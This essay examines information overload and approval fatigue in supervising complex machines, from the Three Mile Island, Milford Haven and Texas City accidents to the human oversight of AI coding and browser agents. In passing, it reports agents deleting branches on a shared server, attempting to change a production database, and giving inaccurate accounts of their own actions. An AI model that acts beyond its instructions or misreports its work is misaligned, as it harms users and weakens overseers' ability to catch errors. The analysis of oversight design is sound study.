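# Information overload and unsupervised automation: the design problem in human oversight of complex machines

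## Supervising a complex machine and the two ways it fails

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process continuously while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. This is common in power stations, chemical plants, aircraft and ships, where computers now make the second-by-second adjustments that people once made by hand. The name comes from an analogy with management, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) set out for the US National Research Council in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A supervisor gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The operator is the person responsible for supervising and correcting the machine, whether in a control room, in a vehicle or at a computer.

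Human supervision of a complex machine can fail in two opposite ways. The machine may send its operator so many reports and questions that the operator cannot keep up, or starts approving whatever it sends out of habit. Or it may run with so little supervision that its faults are noticed only when they do harm. A designer who guards against one failure can easily cause the other, since each added alarm makes a hidden fault less likely but gives the operator more to handle.

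### A refinery and a coding agent

In a refinery control room, an operator supervises many control loops from a console of screens. Each loop uses a sensor, a controller and usually a valve to hold one quantity, such as the level of liquid in a tower, at a chosen value. The industry's rule of thumb is about 200 loops per operator, with an upper limit of around 280, although Chemical Processing's *Accurately Determine Console Operator Workload* reports that a literature search found no study behind the estimate. When a quantity strays too far from its chosen value, the system raises an alarm to signal that something is wrong and needs action. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out before the condition gets worse.

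An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming. The operator, a programmer, describes the task, and the agent reads files, writes code, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses its next step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, under which every file change and command had to wait for the operator's approval, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Users could also switch the approval prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a third arrangement, in which an automatic check lets most actions through and blocks those it classes as dangerous. New sessions on several subscription plans have started in this mode since August 2026.

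In both places, the operator has to notice, understand, decide and intervene. At the refinery, this might mean noticing that the level in a tower is rising, working out whether a blocked outlet or a bad sensor is the cause, choosing between draining the tower and cutting its feed, and moving the right valve in time. The programmer might notice a command that deletes branches (separate lines of work on the same code), realise that the branches are on a server shared with colleagues, decide that the original instruction never covered them, and refuse the command.

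Researchers on industrial plants divide the work in much the same way. Bullemer (2010) models it as a cycle of orienting, evaluating, acting and assessing, where the last step checks whether the action worked. In *Automation*, Sheridan describes the supervisor's job as planning and programming, then monitoring, diagnosing and intervening, and finally learning from experience. In *Operator Situation Awareness & Delivering ASM-compliant High Performance HMIs*, a paper on refinery displays, Reising and Bullemer (2015) say a console should help the operator perceive and understand the state of the plant, and also project where it is heading.

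Supervision fails if any link in this chain breaks. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) write in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* that the person needs enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to change it. A programmer who reads a destructive command after it has run may understand it but can no longer stop it. A programmer who has an approve button but cannot tell what the command would do lacks the knowledge to decide whether to approve it.

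### The dilemma as an argument

The two failures can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. A new complex machine meets situations that its designers did not foresee, so someone must be able to correct it.
2. An operator's attention is limited.
3. A machine that reports everything and asks about everything exceeds that limit.
4. A machine that reports nothing and asks nothing reveals its faults by their consequences.

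It seems to follow that the operator will fail to correct the machine in time, either because they have too much to attend to or because they have no information to act on.

Several sources support the claim about unforeseen situations. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says it is a mistake to assume that automated systems will stay within the conditions their designers planned for. It cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. Practice beforehand has limited value because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, as Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). AI agents also behave in unexpected ways. The incidents in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches on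 a remote server, and another that tried to alter the structure of a production database, which holds the live data a service depends on.

As engineers gain experience with a machine, they can automate the response to more of its faults, and the need for a person shrinks. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control was an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to enter and presses the button that reopens the doors. Few elevators have an operator today, since a sensor in the doorway handles that situation. Even a new machine doesn't need a person for every correction. In a nuclear plant, Sheridan and Hennessy noted, automatic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities, and the operator takes the follow-up actions and manages the less threatening failures. They wanted to keep a person because engineers could not write down, for non-routine situations, what a good outcome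 would be or how the plant would behave. Someone has to be able to step in where that remains true.

Because attention is limited, an operator cannot be aware of everything happening in a large system at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with every fact on the screen. A bigger display may make information easier to find, but the operator still has to weigh it.

Machines have exceeded the limit in past accidents. According to HSE, staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion of July 1994. UIA's encyclopedia entry *Information overload during control of complex equipment* gives the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as its example of operators overwhelmed by warnings. Approval prompts create a similar problem for programmers. Anthropic estimates that they require dozens or hundreds of security decisions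 a day, and users approve 97% of them, though most of the commands are probably harmless.

On March 23, 2005, the liquid in a tower at the Texas City refinery in the United States, normally 6½ feet deep, reached 158 feet. The operators had no usable signal and did not know. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* says investigators found a level transmitter that had been miscalibrated using data sheets probably not updated since 1975. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The transmitter had a silent fault, one that produces no signal a person would notice before it does harm. Its false reading was arguably worse than a blank screen, which would at least have given the operators a reason to check. Automatic control can also hide a fault while working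 as intended, which Bainbridge called camouflage. If a pipe begins to leak, the controller may open a valve wider to make up the loss, and the level looks normal until the valve can open no further.

The dilemma can be false even if all four premises are true. The last two describe extremes, a machine that reports and asks about everything and one that reports and asks about nothing, and nearly every real machine falls between them. The dilemma holds only if there is no good way to select what to report and what to ask. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that there could be one. Their ideal system would supply all the information a particular decision needs "but no more", present it in the most understandable form, alert the operator to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results.

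Designers have to choose which alarms an operator will see before an event happens, although the choice looks easy in hindsight. PTQ (2025), a trade magazine for refiners, describes a hypothetical event that sends an operator 20 alarms when two actions are enough to avert the consequence, and concludes that 18 of the alarms were unnecessary. But there may be no list of the right alarms for the unforeseen situations that made supervision necessary in the first place. The machinery that selects the alarms also has designers who could not foresee everything. EDPS warns that a system may even register its own uncertainty and carry on if nobody has built in a way to hand the decision over.

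AI agents face the same choice when they decide whether to stop and ask. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that files travel expenses and finds that a hotel bill exceeds the nightly cap. It could look for the company's policy on its own or ask whether it should. Stopping at every such question would take away most of the independence that makes the agent useful, but always pushing on risks misreading what the user wanted. Anthropic trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations, and reports that they check in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is some evidence that agents can ask more often when the work is more difficult, but it doesn't show whether they ask at the right moments, which is harder to measure.

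### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Any method of selection makes two kinds of mistakes. Suppose a detector examines each action a machine is about to take and raises an alarm if the action looks dangerous. An alarm about a dangerous action is a hit. A dangerous action that raises no alarm is a miss, and an alarm about a harmless action is a false alarm. How useful the alarms are depends on the miss rate, the false alarm rate, and the base rate, which is the proportion of all actions that are dangerous.

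Take a machine for which 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. The detector catches 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 actions the expected results are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions | 99 hits | 1 miss | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 4,995 false alarms | 94,905 passed correctly | 99,900 |
| All actions | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

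Of the 5,094 alarms, 99 are real, or about 2%. The operator has to look into roughly 51 alarms to find one danger. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate among harmless actions, the share of alarms that are real is

*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the numbers above, this is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.04995), or 0.019. The result surprises people because 99% and 5% both sound like good performance. But harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so 5% of the harmless actions is far more than 99% of the dangerous ones.

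A better hit rate would hardly help. Catching every dangerous action would add one hit to the 99, and the share of real alarms would still be about 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. On a machine where 1 action in 100 was dangerous, about 17% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Only 2% of the detector's alarms are real, but it still cuts the operator's work by about 95%, since an operator who had to approve every action would answer 1,000 requests for each dangerous one. However, with 50 false alarms for every real one, the operator learns to dismiss them. An operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time but would let through every dangerous action.

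The designer can make the detector less sensitive so that it interrupts the operator with fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more real problems. Anthropic found that these two errors, which it calls false positives and false negatives, trade off against each other in practice. The right balance depends on how much harm a miss would do, so the risk of overfilling a tower justifies more interruptions than the risk of deleting a scratch file.

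### Three loads on the operator

The word "overload" covers three different loads that supervision places on people. The first is the amount of information they must take in. The second is the number of requests they must answer, meaning questions or demands for approval that the machine issues before it continues. The third is watching for long periods with nothing to do, which hardly looks like a load.

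Information overload occurs when readings and alarms arrive faster than the operator can interpret them, while the process keeps running. Requests for approval are different because the machine waits for an answer. Each request requires a decision from the operator and delays the work, even when there is very little to read, and a person who has approved a long run of harmless requests may stop examining them. This decline in scrutiny, called approval fatigue, can set in even when the operator could easily keep up with the information.

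Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge reported that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Better machines make this problem worse because, as Saghafian and colleagues explain, operators tend to pay less attention to more reliable automation and are then less able to intervene when needed.

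A refinery operator can face both extremes in a single shift, with hours of quiet followed by a flood of alarms. The average workload for the shift might look moderate, even though the actual workload never was. Counting the control loops would not reveal the problem either.

Removing one load can also create another. A programmer who turns off approval prompts no longer has to answer requests but now has to watch an agent. Anthropic's study of its own users found that many make this change as they gain experience, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers,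 so they have not simply stopped supervising. But interruptions are evidence only of the problems somebody noticed, and the figures don't measure how many the programmer missed while looking at something else.

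## Alarm floods and displays that prevent them

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Engineers often set the threshold at more than ten alarms in ten minutes. A single failure can cause a flood, even with no false alarms, because the quantities in a plant depend on one another and the failure can push dozens of them past their limits.

### How one fault sets off many alarms

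A distillation column is a tower that separates a liquid by boiling it. Vapour leaves at the top, a condenser cools it with water, and the resulting liquid runs into a drum. A pump sends some of this liquid back into the column to keep the top cool. If the cooling-water pump stops, the alarms might arrive in this order:

1. The flow of cooling water falls below its limit.
2. The condenser warms up, and the temperature at its outlet rises above its limit.
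3. Vapour that can no longer condense collects in the column, and the pressure gets too high.
4. Less liquid reaches the drum, so the level there gets too low.
5. A protective switch stops the return pump before it runs dry, which sets off one alarm for the pump and another for the lost flow.
6. The top of the column, which no longer receives cool liquid, overheats.
7. The flow of product to the next unit drops below its limit.

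The operator now has eight alarms for one stopped pump. All of them are correct, so more accurate detectors would not have reduced the number, but together they make the cause harder to find. The order of the alarms depends on how close each quantity already was to its limit and how fast it moved, so the first alarm doesn't always point to the first failure. Without a flow alarm on the cooling water, the list might begin with high pressure, which could equally result from heating the column too strongly. Many alarm lists also put the newest entry at the top, which pushes the oldest and often most informative one off the screen.

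A single quantity can set off many more alarms if it repeatedly crosses its limit. Engineers prevent this with a deadband, a set distance that the value must move back inside the limit before the same alarm can sound again.

### Three accidents

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as intended when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators worried that the system was filling up with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the reactor core, which suffered severe damage. According to the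 President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing some of the information. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms would be a danger, but never resolved the problem. Many alarms were lit even on ordinary days, and a shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52.

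*Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The investigators built a full-scale model of the control room from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions. The alarm panels had no colour coding and no order of priority. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind them. Operators had made about 800 changes to the labels, apparently because the originals were inadequate. The investigators attributed the human errors to the equipment, procedures and training, not to any deficiency in the operators.

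The alarm flood made the stuck valve harder to diagnose, but it was only one of several causes. Even if the operators had seen just ten alarms in perfect order, a light would still have misled them about the valve.

The accident at the Milford Haven refinery on July 24, 1994 began with a thunderstorm. Lightning started a fire that shut down one unit, and the storm disturbed several others, but staff kept the catalytic cracker running. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how flammable liquid was still being pumped into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure-relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons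 escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken half a minute to read, understand and act on, two people working without a pause could have dealt with 44 of them. Some of the remaining 231 would have been repeats or consequences of others, but the operators would have had to read them to find out which.

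HSE also criticised the screens, which gave no overview of the process, and the staff's attempt to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An overview that compared the flow of liquid into and out of the vessel might have exposed the shut valve without any alarm. As at Three Mile Island, the operators had too many signals, and a crucial one was wrong.

In September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. In *Lessons from Longford* (2000), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins writes that long before the explosion, operators had grown used to running the plant with alarms active because most of them had no serious consequence. Warnings that liquid was building up in a tower did not stand out from the rest. The upset that followed stopped the flow of warm oil to a heat exchanger, whose metal became cold and brittle and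 then cracked when the operators restored the flow.

### Alarm limits and how far ships exceed them

Two guides have shaped the alarm limits that industry uses: EEMUA 191, from a British association of companies that own and run industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Both accept an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady running, and ISA-18.2 sets the manageable maximum at about two. For the first ten minutes after a major upset, EEMUA 191 classes up to ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. Just before the explosion at Milford Haven, the operators were receiving 250 alarms every ten minutes.

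The international standard IEC 62682 also sets the peak at ten alarms in ten minutes, and recommends that the ten most frequent alarms account for no more than 5% of the total.

These limits apply to the number of alarms, regardless of what the alarms mean. An operator may easily handle ten alarms from a familiar shutdown but struggle with three from unrelated faults, so a plant can meet the limits and still overwhelm its operators. The limits are more useful for identifying alarm systems that nobody could use properly.

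*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) analysed more than 40 million events logged by the engine-room systems of 11 ships. None of the ships met the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes. The number of alarms in a ship's worst ten-minute period ranged from 21 on a product tanker to 4,691 on a cruise ship. On every ship, the ten most frequent alarms exceeded the limit of 5% of all alarms, and on one ferry they made up 90%. The researchers had chosen ships with good safety records, so conditions elsewhere may be worse.

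The paper gives the period covered by the data as more than 2,000 hours, while MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), which covers a later report on the same research, gives it as more than 2,000 days. Days must be right, because the paper lists a full year (8,760 hours) of alarms from one ship alone.

One of the cruise ships averaged about 2,500 engine-room alarms a day, or 17 every ten minutes, so an average day would count as a continuous flood. The comparison with the standard isn't entirely fair, because IEC 62682 assumes a control room that is always staffed, and many ships leave the engine room unattended for hours. But an alarm in an unattended engine room has to summon an engineer, who may be asleep. On five ships that run this way, alarms interrupted about 63% of night-time rest periods.

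The researchers also counted 163 alarms on the bridge in 2 hours and 41 minutes during a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, almost all from the radar and the electronic charts. The officers, who were mostly looking out of the windows, guessed between 50 and 70. The crew seem to have stopped noticing most of the alarms as separate events that called for a response.

HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response. But when the researchers asked 65 officers about the ten alarms they met most often, only 29% of those alarms required any action. A survey of 96 control-room operators at industrial sites in the late 1990s had found 26%, which suggests that newer technology has done little to make alarms more relevant. Thirty-eight percent of the engineers said that during major faults they always had to accept alarms without time to read them. On one ship, the system let engineers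 acknowledge only one alarm at a time, so two of them had to leave all other work and press buttons until the noise stopped. Another member of that crew told the researchers that the crew had to choose between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe.

Even correct alarms can interfere with the crew's work. The captain of a large cruise ship complained in a letter that the alarms on his bridge exceeded 85 decibels, compared with background noise of 55 to 60, and that the helmsman could not always hear orders. During arrivals, one alarm sounded every 10 to 15 seconds because the ship kept touching the edge of the narrow corridor marked on its electronic chart.

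### Removing and ranking alarms

The simplest remedy is to find the most frequent alarms and fix whatever sets them off. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues tried this on the cruise ship whose yearly record they had examined. One of them spent seven days on board with the engineers and dealt with six of the ten most frequent alarms. Those six had produced about 21% of all alarms in the previous half-year. The shipowner later dealt with the other four, which had produced another 27%.

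MarineLink reports this as a cut of almost 50% over six months. The conference paper calls the reduction retrospective, meaning that it counts past alarms the repairs would have prevented. This count is good evidence of where the alarms came from, but it doesn't establish how many the crew received after the repairs. Other alarms may have replaced the prevented ones, since the ten most frequent alarms had already changed between the first analysis and the visit.

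Nearly all the causes of the alarms were ordinary engineering problems. Two tanks in the ship's steam plant kept setting off alarms because someone had mounted two valves the wrong way round, so their controllers did the opposite of what was intended. Deleting the temperature alarms would have made the control room quieter, but the steam plant still wouldn't have worked properly. The researchers therefore recommend repairing the process before changing any alarm settings.

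Refineries and chemical plants go further and review every alarm, including those that have never sounded. Engineers call this rationalisation. An alarm stays only if it meets set criteria, such as requiring an action that the operator has time to take. The ship study cites what it calls an anecdotal comparison of two pairs of similar manufacturing units at one site. The newer units had about 40% more measuring and control points, but engineers had rationalised all their alarms. In steady operation, the newer units produced about one alarm every ten minutes. Excluding a month when the newer units had a shutdown, the older units had alarm rates up to 20 times higher.

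The difference in floods was much smaller. The older units had only two to three times as many bursts of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, although here the count included the newer units' shutdown. This fits how floods arise, because rationalisation removes alarms that nobody needs, but an individually useful alarm can still arrive with 30 others when a pump fails. Halving the 2,976 alarms in the cruise ship's worst ten minutes would likewise leave almost 1,500.

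Ranking alarms by priority helps operators decide which to read first. ISA-18.2 recommends giving about 5% of alarms the highest priority, 15% a medium one and the rest a low one. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had followed those proportions, about 14 would have had the highest priority, and two operators could at least have read those in 11 minutes. But engineers assign priorities in advance, based on how severe the consequence would be and how soon it would follow, and they usually assume that nothing else is wrong. In a real upset, a low-priority alarm about a valve may point to the cause of all the high-priority ones.

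### Suppressing the alarms that follow from others

Alarm suppression reduces the number of alarms an operator sees during a flood. If a compressor stops, the pressure and flow behind it will fall, so the operator learns nothing from the alarms that confirm it. A program can detect that the compressor has stopped and hide those alarms, or group them under one heading. Some systems also mark the alarm that came first.

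However, suppressing expected alarms may hide the one that matters. Suppose a compressor stops and a pipe behind it breaks, either by coincidence or because of the jolt. The low-pressure alarm would have revealed the break, but it is on the list of expected consequences, so the operator never sees it. Suppression rules depend on the designer's idea of what normally follows a given fault, so they are least reliable in the unforeseen situations that the plant keeps an operator to handle.

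A suppression rule also needs correct information about the state of the machine. At Three Mile Island, a program that hid certain alarms once the relief valve had closed would probably have used the same signal as the indicator light, and so would have hidden evidence that the valve was open. At Milford Haven, the control system also showed the wrong position for a valve. When a sensor or indicator is wrong, suppression based on it can hide the alarms that would have revealed the error.

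But leaving every alarm in place doesn't avoid the danger, because crews suppress alarms themselves. On the cruise ship with 2,500 alarms a day, watchkeepers often silenced an alarm without acknowledging it. The alarm then stayed silent even if the value returned to normal and crossed the limit again. MarineLink reports that some crews physically bypass alarm circuits. A flood of alarms can also hide the important one as effectively as a program could. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues point out that when a protection system shuts down many machines at once, the crew can hardly tell which machine has failed to stop.

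This last problem suggests a safer form of suppression. The designer can list what should happen after a shutdown. The system then hides alarms that match the list and raises a new one if an expected event doesn't occur. For a stopped compressor, the operator would see one message for the shutdown and another if a valve that should have closed stayed open. Operators should still be able to call up the hidden alarms. The design depends on sensors that measure the valve's actual position, and it could miss a broken pipe if the shutdown was expected to cause low pressure anyway. But it would make some faults easier to notice than they would be in a full alarm list.

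### Alarms that state a likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so it looks the same whether danger is unlikely or almost certain. A likelihood alarm shows the operator how probable the danger is, for instance with a yellow light for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault. Since most alarms about rare dangers are false, this would let an operator respond at once to the strongest warnings and check the weaker ones when there is time.

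In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested an automatic monitor that indicated how likely a signal was, either by colour or in a synthetic voice. Participants had to keep a moving target on track while deciding whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. They used the likelihood information in their decisions and divided their attention better between the two tasks, and the extra detail did not necessarily add to their load.

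The experiment had one source of alarms and a signal whose likelihood the experimenters could calculate. In a new plant, nobody knows how often an unforeseen fault will occur, so any percentage on the screen would be partly a guess. Likelihood alarms also help little with the flood that follows a stopped pump. All eight alarms in the distillation example were true, and each would have had a likelihood close to 100%, so the percentages would not have shown the operator which alarm explained the others.

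### Displays that show how the plant should behave

The ship researchers compare a crew that relies on alarms to a motorist in a car without windows, who has to steer by lane-departure warnings. Drivers stay in their lane because they can see the road. An overview display is meant to give operators a similar view by showing the main quantities of the whole process on one screen, so that they notice a drift before any quantity crosses its limit.

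Choosing what to show is hard. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) proposed a method in *Ecological Interface Design*. A designer can't list every fault in advance, but can list the physical laws that the plant obeys when it works. The display should therefore show both the measurements and the relationships that ought to hold between them, because an unforeseen fault will usually break one of these relationships.

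Conservation of mass gives the simplest example. Over any period, the amount of liquid in a tank changes according to

change in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time.

If 10 litres a second flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 4 litres a second. If the measured gain is only 2, either liquid is escaping somewhere or one of the three instruments is wrong. A conventional display shows all three numbers, perhaps on different pages, and leaves the operator to do the subtraction. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. The slope of the line shows how fast the level should be rising, so the operator can see at a glance whether it is rising at that rate.

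Vicente and Rasmussen arrange such displays in levels. The top level shows the purpose of the plant, such as how much hot water it must deliver. The lower levels show, in order, the flows of mass and energy, functions such as heating and pumping, the individual components, and the components' appearance and location. An operator who sees that the output is wrong can move down through the levels to find out why.

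This approach might have helped at Texas City, where the faulty transmitter hid the rising level in the tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the control-room display did not clearly show the imbalance between the flows into and out of the tower. If the display had shown both flows side by side, the operators could have seen that the tower was filling, whatever the transmitter indicated.

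*Inducing Effective Operator Control through Ecological Interface Design* (Pawlak and Vicente, 1996) compared two displays for a small simulated plant. Participants had to keep two water tanks supplied and heated to meet changing demands. One display showed only the components and their settings, while the other, the ecological display, also showed the balances of mass and energy. The study found no difference in performance while the plant was working normally, but when something broke, people with the ecological display detected the fault sooner and diagnosed it more accurately.

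In *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design on Skill Acquisition*, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had participants control the same kind of plant almost daily for six months. Average completion times were about the same for both displays, but participants with the simpler one occasionally took about twice as long as usual. A company that judged the displays by average performance might see no reason to pay for the ecological one, since its advantage appeared mainly when things went wrong.

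The studies had few participants and used a two-tank system far simpler than a refinery. A real plant may lack the instruments to calculate every balance, and an operator who sees a broken relationship can't tell from it which measurement to distrust. Still, of the remedies discussed here, this one handles unforeseen faults best, because the designer needs to know how the plant works but not how it will fail.

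### The activity record of an AI agent

An AI agent usually leaves its human supervisor a long record of what it did. The record may contain the agent's plan, a description of each step and the reason for it, and screenshots of the web pages it visited. Like an alarm list, the record can contain every fact an operator needs and still be too long to use.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find an agent's errors from such a record. Its three studies, with 12 people each, used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent works in a web browser. All the participants worked for a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

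In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked the results. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Even so, 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did 5 of 10 attempts to collect a set of recipes. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer.

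Most participants found the record wordy and repetitive, and it could also be wrong. One participant who ordered extra dishes with a pizza read that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket in the browser contained two. The valve light at Three Mile Island was wrong in the same way, because it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

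For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second explained the answer in a short text with links to the evidence. The third, which they called a specification, left the steps aside and listed what the answer had to satisfy, together with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, with these results:

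| Summary | Wrong answers identified | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The summaries came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But the participants' explanations support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look reasonable while hiding how badly the agent carried out a step.

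In the third study, 12 new participants compared the ordinary record with a display that combined it with the specification. Coloured marks showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and a click led to the relevant passage or screenshot. Each person judged two right and two wrong answers with each display. Those who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement.

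Participants made 48 judgments with each display, so the rise from 73% to 77% means 37 correct judgments instead of 35. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and accepted two more right answers with the new display than with the old record. On this evidence, the new display did not help participants catch more errors.

The new display made people more confident in their mistakes. Participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The sample was small, the range of uncertainty for this difference only just excludes zero, and the range for the time saved includes zero. Many participants also used the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the differences between the two displays.

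The way the researchers marked the requirements could explain the misplaced confidence. They prepared the marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent had claimed to meet it, even if the claim was false. An ecological display of a tank can expose a faulty level sensor because the flow meters provide independent evidence, but the specification had no second source to compare with the agent's account. Because it organised that account well, it made the account easier to believe as well as easier to check.

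People who have access to an agent's work may still not find the evidence they need. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people supervising agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and some misread the evidence they did obtain. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A visible failure could prompt them to look more closely, but the effect did not always last.

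## Repeated approval requests

Suppose a coding agent asks its operator for approval every two minutes, and each request takes 15 seconds to read and judge. The operator spends an eighth of the time answering, a far lighter workload than operators faced in the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven. But if 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, a dangerous one will come up about once in 33 hours of work. By then the operator will have approved hundreds of requests without any harm resulting.

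Slowing the machine down would relieve an alarm flood but do little to prevent approval fatigue, because almost every request would still be harmless.

### How approving becomes a habit

People search less thoroughly for things they rarely find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An operator who has learned that requests are nearly always harmless may similarly miss a harmful one.

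Each request also interrupts the work that the machine was supposed to speed up. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that approving requests defeats the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another read the requests before answering and found it exhausting. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. One-third of them said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think this is probably an underestimate.

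Operators get little feedback when they wrongly approve a request. If a programmer refuses a harmless command, the agent stops or tries something slower, and the programmer notices the delay immediately. But approving a dangerous command often has no visible effect. If the agent copies a password to an outside server, the harm may not appear for weeks, and a reckless deletion may do no harm because the folder happened to be empty.

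Reading a request carefully also helps less when the request explains little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way people reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but the program could contain any code.

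### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect, named after the fable of the shepherd boy, is the tendency to respond less to a warning after a series of false alarms. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelled the threat. When he repeated the warning, they showed weaker physical signs of fear.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave participants a demanding computer task while alarms sounded, and varied the share of true alarms between groups. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them.

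This compromise works badly if people can't tell a true alarm from a false one before responding. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will catch only a quarter of the true ones. With the detector described earlier, an operator who matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true would answer about 2% of them and catch two of the 99 dangers flagged.

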